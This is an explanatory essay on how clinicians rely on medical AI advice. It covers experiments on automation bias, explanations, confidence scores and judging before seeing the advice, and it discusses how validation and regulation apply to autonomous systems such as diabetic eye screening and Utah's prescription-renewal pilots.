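The physicians imagined treating an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug whose effectiveness was unproven. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians saw no explanations, so these experiments test only their trust in the AI's labels.

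In the first experiment, which had 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. On average, each physician left about 13 patients in the "low" group untreated, which would mean six to seven fewer recoveries than if all of them had been treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, while the correct answer for both was 50.

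In the second experiment, with 118 participants, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was now zero. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group. They generally failed to recognize that the labels were wrong and the drug was useless, although they had all the information they needed to do so.

Part of the reason may be that the labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "high" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. About five of the six or seven she left untreated also recovered. The recovery rate was the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment make a stronger impression than five without it. In the "low" group, she would have seen only about eight recoveries after treatment. A doctor who believes the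 labels treats more of the "high" patients, and their recoveries then seem to confirm the labels.

Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These are fair reasons for deferring on the first few patients, but they are less convincing for the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. The task was also very artificial. Real doctors know their patients' histories and can draw on years of medical knowledge, but they see outcomes later and less clearly than these participants did, which should make those outcomes harder to learn from.

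### Mammograms and language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports some of the largest effects of wrong advice, from an experiment on reading mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

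Advice from a language model is different because it usually arrives as fluent prose with reasons included. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, so they should have been better prepared than most.

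Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so they made errors with advice they had chosen to look at.

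Only part of the 14 points reflects automation bias, because every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT. Bad advice misled some physicians who would otherwise have been right, which is automation bias, but it merely failed to help others who would have been wrong without good advice. Jabbour and colleagues' design is better in this respect, because they knew how accurate their clinicians were without AI. The ChatGPT trial also didn't compare a diagnosis alone with a diagnosis plus an explanation, so it can't show how much of the effect came from ChatGPT's explanations.

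*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, who had also had AI training. Again, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating, which the researchers produced by averaging the judgements of three other language models. The physicians with these extra cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

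Qazi and colleagues added information about how far to trust each recommendation, but did not explain how ChatGPT had reached it. Their result suggests that physicians can adjust their reliance case by case if someone tells them which cases are doubtful. In practice, the warnings have to be right, which is difficult because three language models may well fail on the same cases as a fourth.

### How trust outruns reliability

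*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* sets out how explanations are supposed to protect patients. A doctor who receives unsafe advice notices a gap or error in the explanation and therefore rejects the advice. This can fail at more than one point. In the Michigan study, many clinicians seem not to have recognised a highlighted collarbone as a defect. People may also notice a defect and follow the advice anyway, like the participants in the paediatric study who concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

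Clinicians may also never assess the explanation at all. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which adding an explanation made advice more influential, and poor explanations did this as well as good ones. The participants apparently took having an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. If clinicians do the same, an explanation will raise their trust by the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong, contrary to premise 4. The evidence that clinicians do this is weaker. In a study of software for choosing antidepressants, explanations failed to protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations. But the Michigan heatmaps and the AI Clinician's lists of measurements did not increase reliance on the advice.

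Most of these results fit a simpler account, in which clinicians compare the advice with what they already think, accept it if it seems close enough, and make little use of the explanation either way. If so, how far their trust can exceed the advice's reliability depends mainly on how well they could have managed alone. The physicians on the simulated ward had already chosen a dose and the unsafe advice was absurd, so they let through only 17% of it. At the other extreme, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which 50 general practitioners, who are not skin specialists, had to diagnose a skin problem, and only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice from an AI. The radiologists fall in between, with the most experienced doing best. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

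If this account is right, clinicians least need an explanation when they can see for themselves that the advice is wrong, and when they can't, they often lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with the explanation either. Any doctor would refuse to extubate a deeply unconscious patient, whatever the software recommended. But the recommendation to extubate Mrs A looks reasonable, and so would an accurate explanation of it, because neither takes account of her cough.

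## What helps clinicians tell good advice from bad

The heatmaps in the Michigan experiment made clinicians only slightly more accurate on average. The maps may have made almost no difference to anyone, or they may have helped some clinicians a good deal and misled others nearly as much. Researchers have to test the same clinicians with and without maps to find out which, because each clinician in this experiment saw predictions only one way.

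### Ten sonographers

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, a doctor training as a specialist. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They went through the images three times, at least a day apart: first unaided, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The AI compares parts of each image with parts of scans in its training data, and the explanation showed the matching parts.

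The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates, and to 14.3 when explanations were added. The second drop was not statistically significant. Six participants did better with explanations than with estimates alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days.

The AI's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants could improve just by following it more. One sonographer's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of images to 98% once she saw explanations, and her error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and her error rose by 4.4 days. She wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Neither necessarily became better at telling the AI's good estimates from its bad ones. A third may have used the explanations more as their designers hoped. Her error also fell by 7.1 days, but she agreed with the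 AI on only 37% of images. She said that the explanations suggested where to look, although they were sometimes "completely off".

Some of this variation is probably chance or practice, since the explanations always came last. Two participants stayed within the AI's suggested range on every image in both stages, and their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days. The larger changes are less likely to be chance or practice, and they correlated strongly with how helpful participants later rated the explanations. In the AI Clinician studies, by contrast, doctors' ratings did not track their behaviour. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to decide who should see explanations. With only ten participants, however, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

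Nicolson and colleagues also had to define appropriate reliance for a task in which no estimate is simply right or wrong. For each image, they compared the AI's error with the participant's unaided error. The participant should have moved towards the AI's estimate if it was closer to the truth than her unaided estimate, and not if it was further away.

Suppose a fetus is 25 weeks old and a sonographer's first estimate is 22. If the AI suggests 24, any move towards it counts as appropriate reliance, and staying at 22 counts as underreliance. If the AI suggests 29, it is four weeks out and she is only three weeks out, so any move towards it counts as overreliance. This measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but if she moved from 22 to 25 after seeing the AI's 29, that would still count as overreliance even though she would be exactly right. This is because the measure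 depends on whether the AI's estimate was closer than her first one, not on whether her estimate improved.

On this measure, participants' reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly and may have fallen slightly. Participants spent an average of 19.6 seconds on each image with explanations and 17.2 seconds without, which was also not a significant difference.

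### Experience, task and form of explanation

Radiologists also vary in how they respond to AI. Axis Imaging News' *How AI tools impact radiologists differently* describes an analysis led by Harvard Medical School in which AI assistance interfered with some radiologists' performance. According to Nicolson and colleagues, years of experience did not clearly predict who would benefit.

Experience might still affect whether particular kinds of explanation help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marks on the X-ray helped non-specialists but not radiologists. This pattern probably doesn't come from a general liking or dislike of algorithms, because the physicians' ratings of the advice barely depended on its supposed source, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

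Research on melanoma provides at most weak evidence of the opposite pattern. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), which had 116 participants, more experienced clinicians gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, but the gain was unrelated to experience. These results may differ from the X-ray study's because a mark on a film mainly helps someone who would have missed the abnormality, while an explanation modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning may be more useful to someone who can judge that reasoning.

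In a larger study, researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared ways of explaining AI predictions about skin disease. They tested predictions with a confidence score alone, and with similar images, heatmaps or a language model's written explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every kind of explanation made laypeople more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Written explanations made laypeople more confident even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best with no explanation.

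Differences in the tasks may explain why that last result seems to contradict the gains in the melanoma studies. Clinicians in the newer study had to list possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions, so an explanation could mislead them in more ways. Performance also varied by image, with the AI doing better than people when signs of disease were subtle and worse when an image had atypical features or irrelevant objects. An average over both kinds of image would hide the cases in which a clinician can contribute most.

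The form of an explanation can matter even within one specialty. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 radiography experiment in which Prinster and colleagues compared local with global explanations. Local explanations pointed to features of the patient's own image, while global ones relied on prototypes, typical examples of what the system had learned to recognise. Radiologists given local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's recommendations, and largely unaware of the influence. Clinicians who don't notice this influence can't be expected to correct for it when the recommendation is wrong.

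### When clinicians reject correct advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice, which was the worry in most of the experiments with deliberate errors. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read each scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on the version of the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians and trainees. The AI was wrong on 20% of scans.

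Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. The annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Compared with unaided reading, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%. That figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations. Correct annotated advice did not significantly reduce reading time.

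The finding that underreliance did more harm depends partly on how often the AI was right. A doctor who rejected 15% of correct advice and accepted half of wrong advice would make six mistakes from underreliance and five from overreliance if the AI were right on 40 scans and wrong on 10. If the AI were wrong on half the scans, as in the Michigan experiment, she would make about four mistakes from underreliance and twelve or thirteen from overreliance. Overreliance would then look like the main problem, even though her habits were the same.

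Counting mistakes also leaves out their consequences, as the weighted harm in the worked example showed. A doctor who wrongly rejects a warning of bleeding may send home a patient who needs surgery, while one who wrongly accepts a warning may order an unnecessary scan. The difference in harm between these two kinds of error could easily be larger than the difference in their number.

Underreliance also occurs beyond brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and heart tracings. AI advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious error than following bad advice.

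The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation in a 2023 paper on radiologists (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a blurred film leads both a radiologist and the AI to miss a fracture, their agreement is weak evidence that the bone is intact, but the radiologist may take it as confirmation. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would address the first mistake but could make the second worse.

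### Confidence scores and results on similar cases

An explanation gives a clinician the reasons for an output. She could instead see an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. This could be the system's own confidence score or its accuracy on similar patients, which researchers can calculate from past cases with known answers.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared the two in an experiment with 272 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform. The participants, who were not clinicians, judged whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning after each case whether they had been right.

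The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the eight errors so that the AI's confidence score and its accuracy on similar cases were both high for four of them and both low for the other four. To find similar cases, they trained a decision tree to predict where the AI went wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

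The table converts Behzad and colleagues' estimates into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of following the advice were twice those for participants who saw only the prediction.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Following right advice | Following wrong advice that looked reliable | Following wrong advice that looked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
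| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, mainly because they followed right advice more often. They also followed wrong advice more often when the display made it look reliable, and less often when it made it look unreliable. If people would otherwise have followed 80% of wrong advice, the odds ratio of 2.8 for reliable-looking errors would raise that to 92%, and the odds ratio of 0.61 for unreliable-looking errors would lower it to 71%. The two effects roughly cancelled out because the researchers had made half the errors look reliable. With a system whose errors mostly looked reliable, either aid would increase overreliance.

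The same researchers and a colleague apply these results to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026). They state that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The original figures don't support this. People were more likely to follow such advice when they saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases than when they saw only the prediction. They were more likely still to follow it when they saw the confidence score, but the difference between showing accuracy and showing confidence was not significant.

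Physicians might respond differently, because they know more about their task than most people know about strangers' incomes, and they rarely learn the right answer seconds after each decision. The evidence from clinicians is mixed. High confidence scores led to overreliance in Rezaeian and Asan's breast cancer experiment, but the traffic lights and ratings that Qazi and colleagues added to ChatGPT's recommendations improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

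Much depends on whether the score is reliable. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of how well AI models pass uncertain cases to a radiologist. Several would have done much better if they had guessed less, and many models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case.

Either number is quick to read, though Behzad and colleagues did not compare the groups' times. Results on similar cases take far more work to produce, because a hospital has to follow up past patients and decide which of them count as similar. But those results could reflect information that a confidence score leaves out. The weaning software does not use Mrs A's cough strength, so its confidence score won't reflect it either. The hospital could still group past patients by cough strength. If the software had been right for 85%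 of patients with a strong cough and 55% of those with a weak one, her doctor would have a good reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Examples to check the answer against

Clinicians could also check an answer directly if the system gave them something to compare it with. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a simple way of doing this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. When the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung, for example, the screen shows four X-rays that other physicians have identified as showing collapsed lungs. The doctor compares them with her patient's X-ray and decides whether the diagnosis fits. The method doesn't involve explaining how the AI reached its answer, so there is no explanation whose fidelity needs checking.

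In an online survey, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. They read three films without AI, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a saliency map, and three with the diagnosis and the four comparison films. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the films correctly. The table gives the physicians' accuracy. The first row covers films read without advice, so its columns separate the films the AI would have got right from those it would have got wrong.

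| What physicians saw | Films the AI got right | Films the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison films | 69% | 27% |

The comparison films may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, although the five-point gain over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. The films had no measurable effect when the diagnosis was wrong. Overall accuracy would be about 55% with comparison films and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

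The test on wrong advice was not very informative, because the AI's errors fell on difficult films. Physicians working alone got only 24% of these right, so bad advice could change few correct answers to wrong ones. The design of the aid may also be part of the problem. All four films show the diagnosis that the AI proposed, so a doctor looking for a resemblance will often find one. Adding films of the next most likely diagnosis would let her compare the two, but she would have more films to read. Solomon and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but not reading time, and even four extra films must add to it.

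### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for design features that make people think before accepting an answer. They expect these features to reduce overreliance, and there is some evidence that they do. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people often deferred even to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. In the MIT-led skin study, showing explanations before people had formed their own view increased their reliance on the AI.

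A trial from November 2026, described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), gave a worse result. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI for classifying heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Without prompting, just one physician in eight mentioned the decline, and a direct question raised that to three in eight. In the final block, physicians who judged the sounds before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first.

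With so few physicians, the gap between 52% and 65% could be chance, and real systems rarely fail so completely. Still, the trial provides no evidence that judging first protected anyone. Judging first can only help clinicians who form a reasonably reliable opinion and will keep it when the system disagrees. Confident clinicians may instead stick with a first answer when the advice is better. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* all judged first, and they mostly erred by ignoring good advice.

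Kraft and colleagues' experiment suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may work better if the clinician then gets detailed help checking that judgment. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. They worked unaided, with opaque AI assistance, or with transparent assistance that showed confidence scores and the signals that had most influenced the AI. The assistance was available either from the start or only after they had finished scoring, as a check on their work.

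Transparent assistance had the clearest advantage over opaque assistance when scorers used it to check their work afterwards, improving their median performance at identifying individual arousals by about 30%. Transparent assistance took longer than opaque assistance, and checking afterwards took longer than having help from the start, which most participants preferred. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

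The 30% gain needs some caution. Kraft and colleagues measured it against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so a scorer who accepted more of its suggestions would tend to score better almost automatically. The transparent version also combined confidence scores with explanations, and either might have produced the gain. The AI made ordinary mistakes during the experiment, but the researchers planted none. They had set it to miss as few arousals as possible, which meant more false alarms, so a scorer checking its suggestions would mainly have needed to reject those.

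Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice takes about as long as working without AI, plus the time needed to compare the two. That may be acceptable for a decision such as extubation, which the doctor has to think through anyway. It would defeat the purpose of software that a hospital bought to clear a backlog of scans.

### Training on a system's failures

Clinicians might recognise more errors if they knew what a system's errors look like. For example, seeing a few cases of a network inferring age from bones might have helped the clinicians in the Michigan experiment interpret a highlighted collarbone. Such training could reduce overreliance for the kinds of error it covers, and could also reduce underreliance if it taught clinicians where the system is strong.

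General instruction in AI is probably not enough, since ChatGPT's errors misled many of the Pakistani physicians despite their 20-hour course. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. Practice with explanations might help. None of the participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and several found the explanations confusing despite written instructions and demonstration videos.

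Behzad and colleagues' ten practice cases come closer to training on failures, since the AI was wrong on two of them and participants saw the right answers. People who did well in practice also did well afterwards. But every group had the same practice, so this may only show that some people were better at the task. A direct test would train some clinicians on a system's known errors, leave others untrained, and then give both groups new cases that include some wrong advice.

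Neely suggests that organisations add known errors to the cases their reviewers see and measure how many the reviewers catch. These checks could also train clinicians if they were told afterwards what they had missed. The test cases would add to clinicians' work without helping any patient, by roughly 2% if one case in 50 were a test. The hospital would also have to make sure that no planted recommendation reached a real patient, and the planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones. For the weaning software, a useful test case would be a patient with a good breathing index, little need for oxygen and a weak cough.

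## Trust in systems whose decisions no clinician checks one by one

Comparison films, confidence scores and planted errors all depend on a clinician looking at the case. When DERM discharges a patient with a benign mole, no clinician reviews the discharge. Even an excellent explanation of the decision couldn't help anyone catch a mistake, because nobody would read it at the time.

Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the software, but they decide once, for a whole class of patients. Lawton can stand beside his ventilator and switch it off at the first odd step. A hospital that adopts DERM has to decide in advance which patients it will assess, what happens to the ones it can't assess, and who would notice if its performance got worse. The hospital trusts the system as used under those conditions. Some people, such as an engineer investigating a run of errors, may still read explanations,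 but later and for a different purpose.

The formula from the worked example shows roughly how accurate a system must be before a hospital hands over a task. Clinicians who accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones do some harm by rejecting right answers and prevent some by catching errors. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, patients are better off without these clinicians' review only when the system is right more than 90% of the time. If the clinicians accepted 80% of wrong answers too, the threshold would fall to 75%. The case for keeping a human check therefore depends on how many errors clinicians catch, and in several of the experiments they caught few.

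### The argument from reliability

Some commentators hold that trust in a computer's decisions requires more than accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London describes their view that the system, or an expert relying on it, should be able to justify a recommendation with a causal model of the body and principles for acting on that knowledge.

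London replies that doctors often lack such knowledge too. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave flecainide to heart attack survivors because it suppressed the extra heartbeats that seemed to precede sudden death. A trial then showed that it made these patients more likely to die. London argues that if doctors trust a good trial over a good theory for drugs, they should not reject an accurate system because nobody can explain its outputs. He wants regulators to require testing on a specific task and to restrict the system to that task.

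Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar position from the theory of knowledge. On their account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability can come from validation tests, checks that small changes to the inputs don't upset the results, the method's past successes and failures, and the expert knowledge used to build it. None of this requires anyone to follow the computation. They also point out that a second algorithm that explains the first needs its own justification. Arun and colleagues' tests of saliency maps illustrate this, because testing the maps was the only way to find out whether they could be trusted.

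The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it implies a higher standard of evidence for software than its supporters sometimes acknowledge. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of diagnostic software measure only whether the answer was right. Aspirin tablets are also the same everywhere, but a network's output depends on the camera, local record-keeping habits and the latest update, so a hospital can't assume that a result from elsewhere will hold.

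Someone can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but challenge them on this point. Durán and Jongsma largely concede it, holding that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act, and that someone must still deliberate about what would be best. Their argument therefore doesn't by itself support a system that acts with no clinician present.

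One possible reply is that people can deliberate beforehand. Clinicians who write a rule that everyone with a positive eye scan should see a specialist have already weighed the reasons for it. This reply is much less plausible in Mrs A's case. A 79% chance of staying off the ventilator may be worth taking for one patient but not for another who dreads having the tube put back, and no rule written in advance can settle that for her. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, makes a roughly similar distinction. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks explanations.

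### Unusual patients and new hospitals

Good average performance is little evidence of how a system will handle a patient unlike those in the test. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that doctors accept the same limit with drugs is weaker when no doctor is involved, because a doctor who prescribes a drug sees the patient and may notice something odd. An autonomous system can detect the oddity only through its inputs. Developers can exclude groups they haven't tested it on and make the software refer difficult cases to a person. This helps a lot with the kinds of difficulty they foresaw, but software with no input for cough strength will never refer a patient because of a weak cough.

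A system's performance can also drop at a new site, or may never have been as good as the seller believed. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model built by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, before independent researchers had published much about how well it worked. The model alerts staff and doesn't act alone, but hospitals had to decide whether to trust it much as they would an autonomous system, because it was proprietary and few users could examine it.

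In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not, where guessing would give a result of 0.5. The result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not already received timely antibiotics.

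Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. If so, a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures to predict how well the model would work there. In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

A later Michigan study may partly explain the poor results. In that study, the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that the doctors already suspected sepsis.

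Critics of the reliability argument can fairly say that explanations are meant for cases like this. Validation showed that the model was poor, but a hospital that wants to fix a model, or predict where else it will fail, needs to know why it performs poorly. A list of inputs with "antibiotics ordered" near the top might have alerted a doctor to the problem years earlier. Supporters can reply that the researchers found the cause by varying the timing of the test, without explaining any single alert, and that nobody had shown the model to be reliable. I think both sides are right, because reliability can justify using a model, and understanding the model helps the people who maintain it keep it reliable.

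### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Many patients never get the yearly eye check. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's clinic do the check without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software returns either a referral to a specialist or an instruction to screen again in 12 months. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised.

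Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, and colleagues published the pivotal trial of the company's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, none of whom had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours' training. Specialist graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin determined who had retinopathy, using wider photographs and a retinal scan that were not given to the software.

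The trial tested whether the software could detect "more than mild" disease. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). The software detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

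In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, those rates would mean that out of 1,000 patients, the software refers 87 who have it and 84 who don't, and misses 13 who have it. A specialist will soon see the 84 and correct the mistake. About 98% of the software's negative results would be correct, but nobody will look at the 13 missed patients until their next screening, so negative results need the most evidence.

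The software also checks the quality of each photograph. If one is too poor to grade, it prompts the operator to take another, and the operator can use drops to widen the pupils. In the trial, 33 of the 852 patients whom the Wisconsin graders could assess still got no result. These patients should see a specialist. The trial's 87% sensitivity excludes them, so it holds for a screening programme only if they actually go. If the disease was as common among the 33 as among the rest, about eight of them had it, and a programme that lost track of them would detect 84% of cases instead of 87%.

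Ungradable pictures can be far more common elsewhere. A different eye-screening system, which Google tried in clinics in Thailand, rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, according to a 2020 study by Emma Beede and colleagues. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and patients whose images were rejected faced a trip to another hospital that many didn't need. The system was designed to reject poor images rather than guess, but this made it much less useful to the clinics.

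Engineers can partly inspect how IDx-DR reaches a result, because its developers built separate detectors for the bleeding and other damage that specialists look for. The clinic receives only the result, though, so its staff have to rely on the trial and the conditions of use. Those conditions exclude pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people who already have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision.

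The pivotal trial didn't measure whether patients kept their sight. A later randomised trial in 164 young people with diabetes came a little closer by measuring whether they completed an eye exam. All of those offered the AI check at their diabetes clinic did, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist as usual. For patients who would otherwise get no exam, a test that misses one case in eight is a large improvement.

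### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah's programme, a regulator is trying to withdraw doctors' review in steps. Doctronic's chatbot checks the patient's identity, compares a photograph of the pill bottle with a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription or, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, transfers the patient to one of the company's own doctors. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025.

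Utah has since approved other pilots that follow a similar plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the terms for Legion Health, which renews mental health prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose software may write first-time prescriptions for acne.

| Pilot | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a sample | Agreement needed to advance |
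|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Measured, but no figure set |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients (two doctors each) | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95%, and no serious adverse events |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is sensible because the original list ran from hay fever tablets to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a good record with hay fever tablets is little evidence of how the system will handle blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide.

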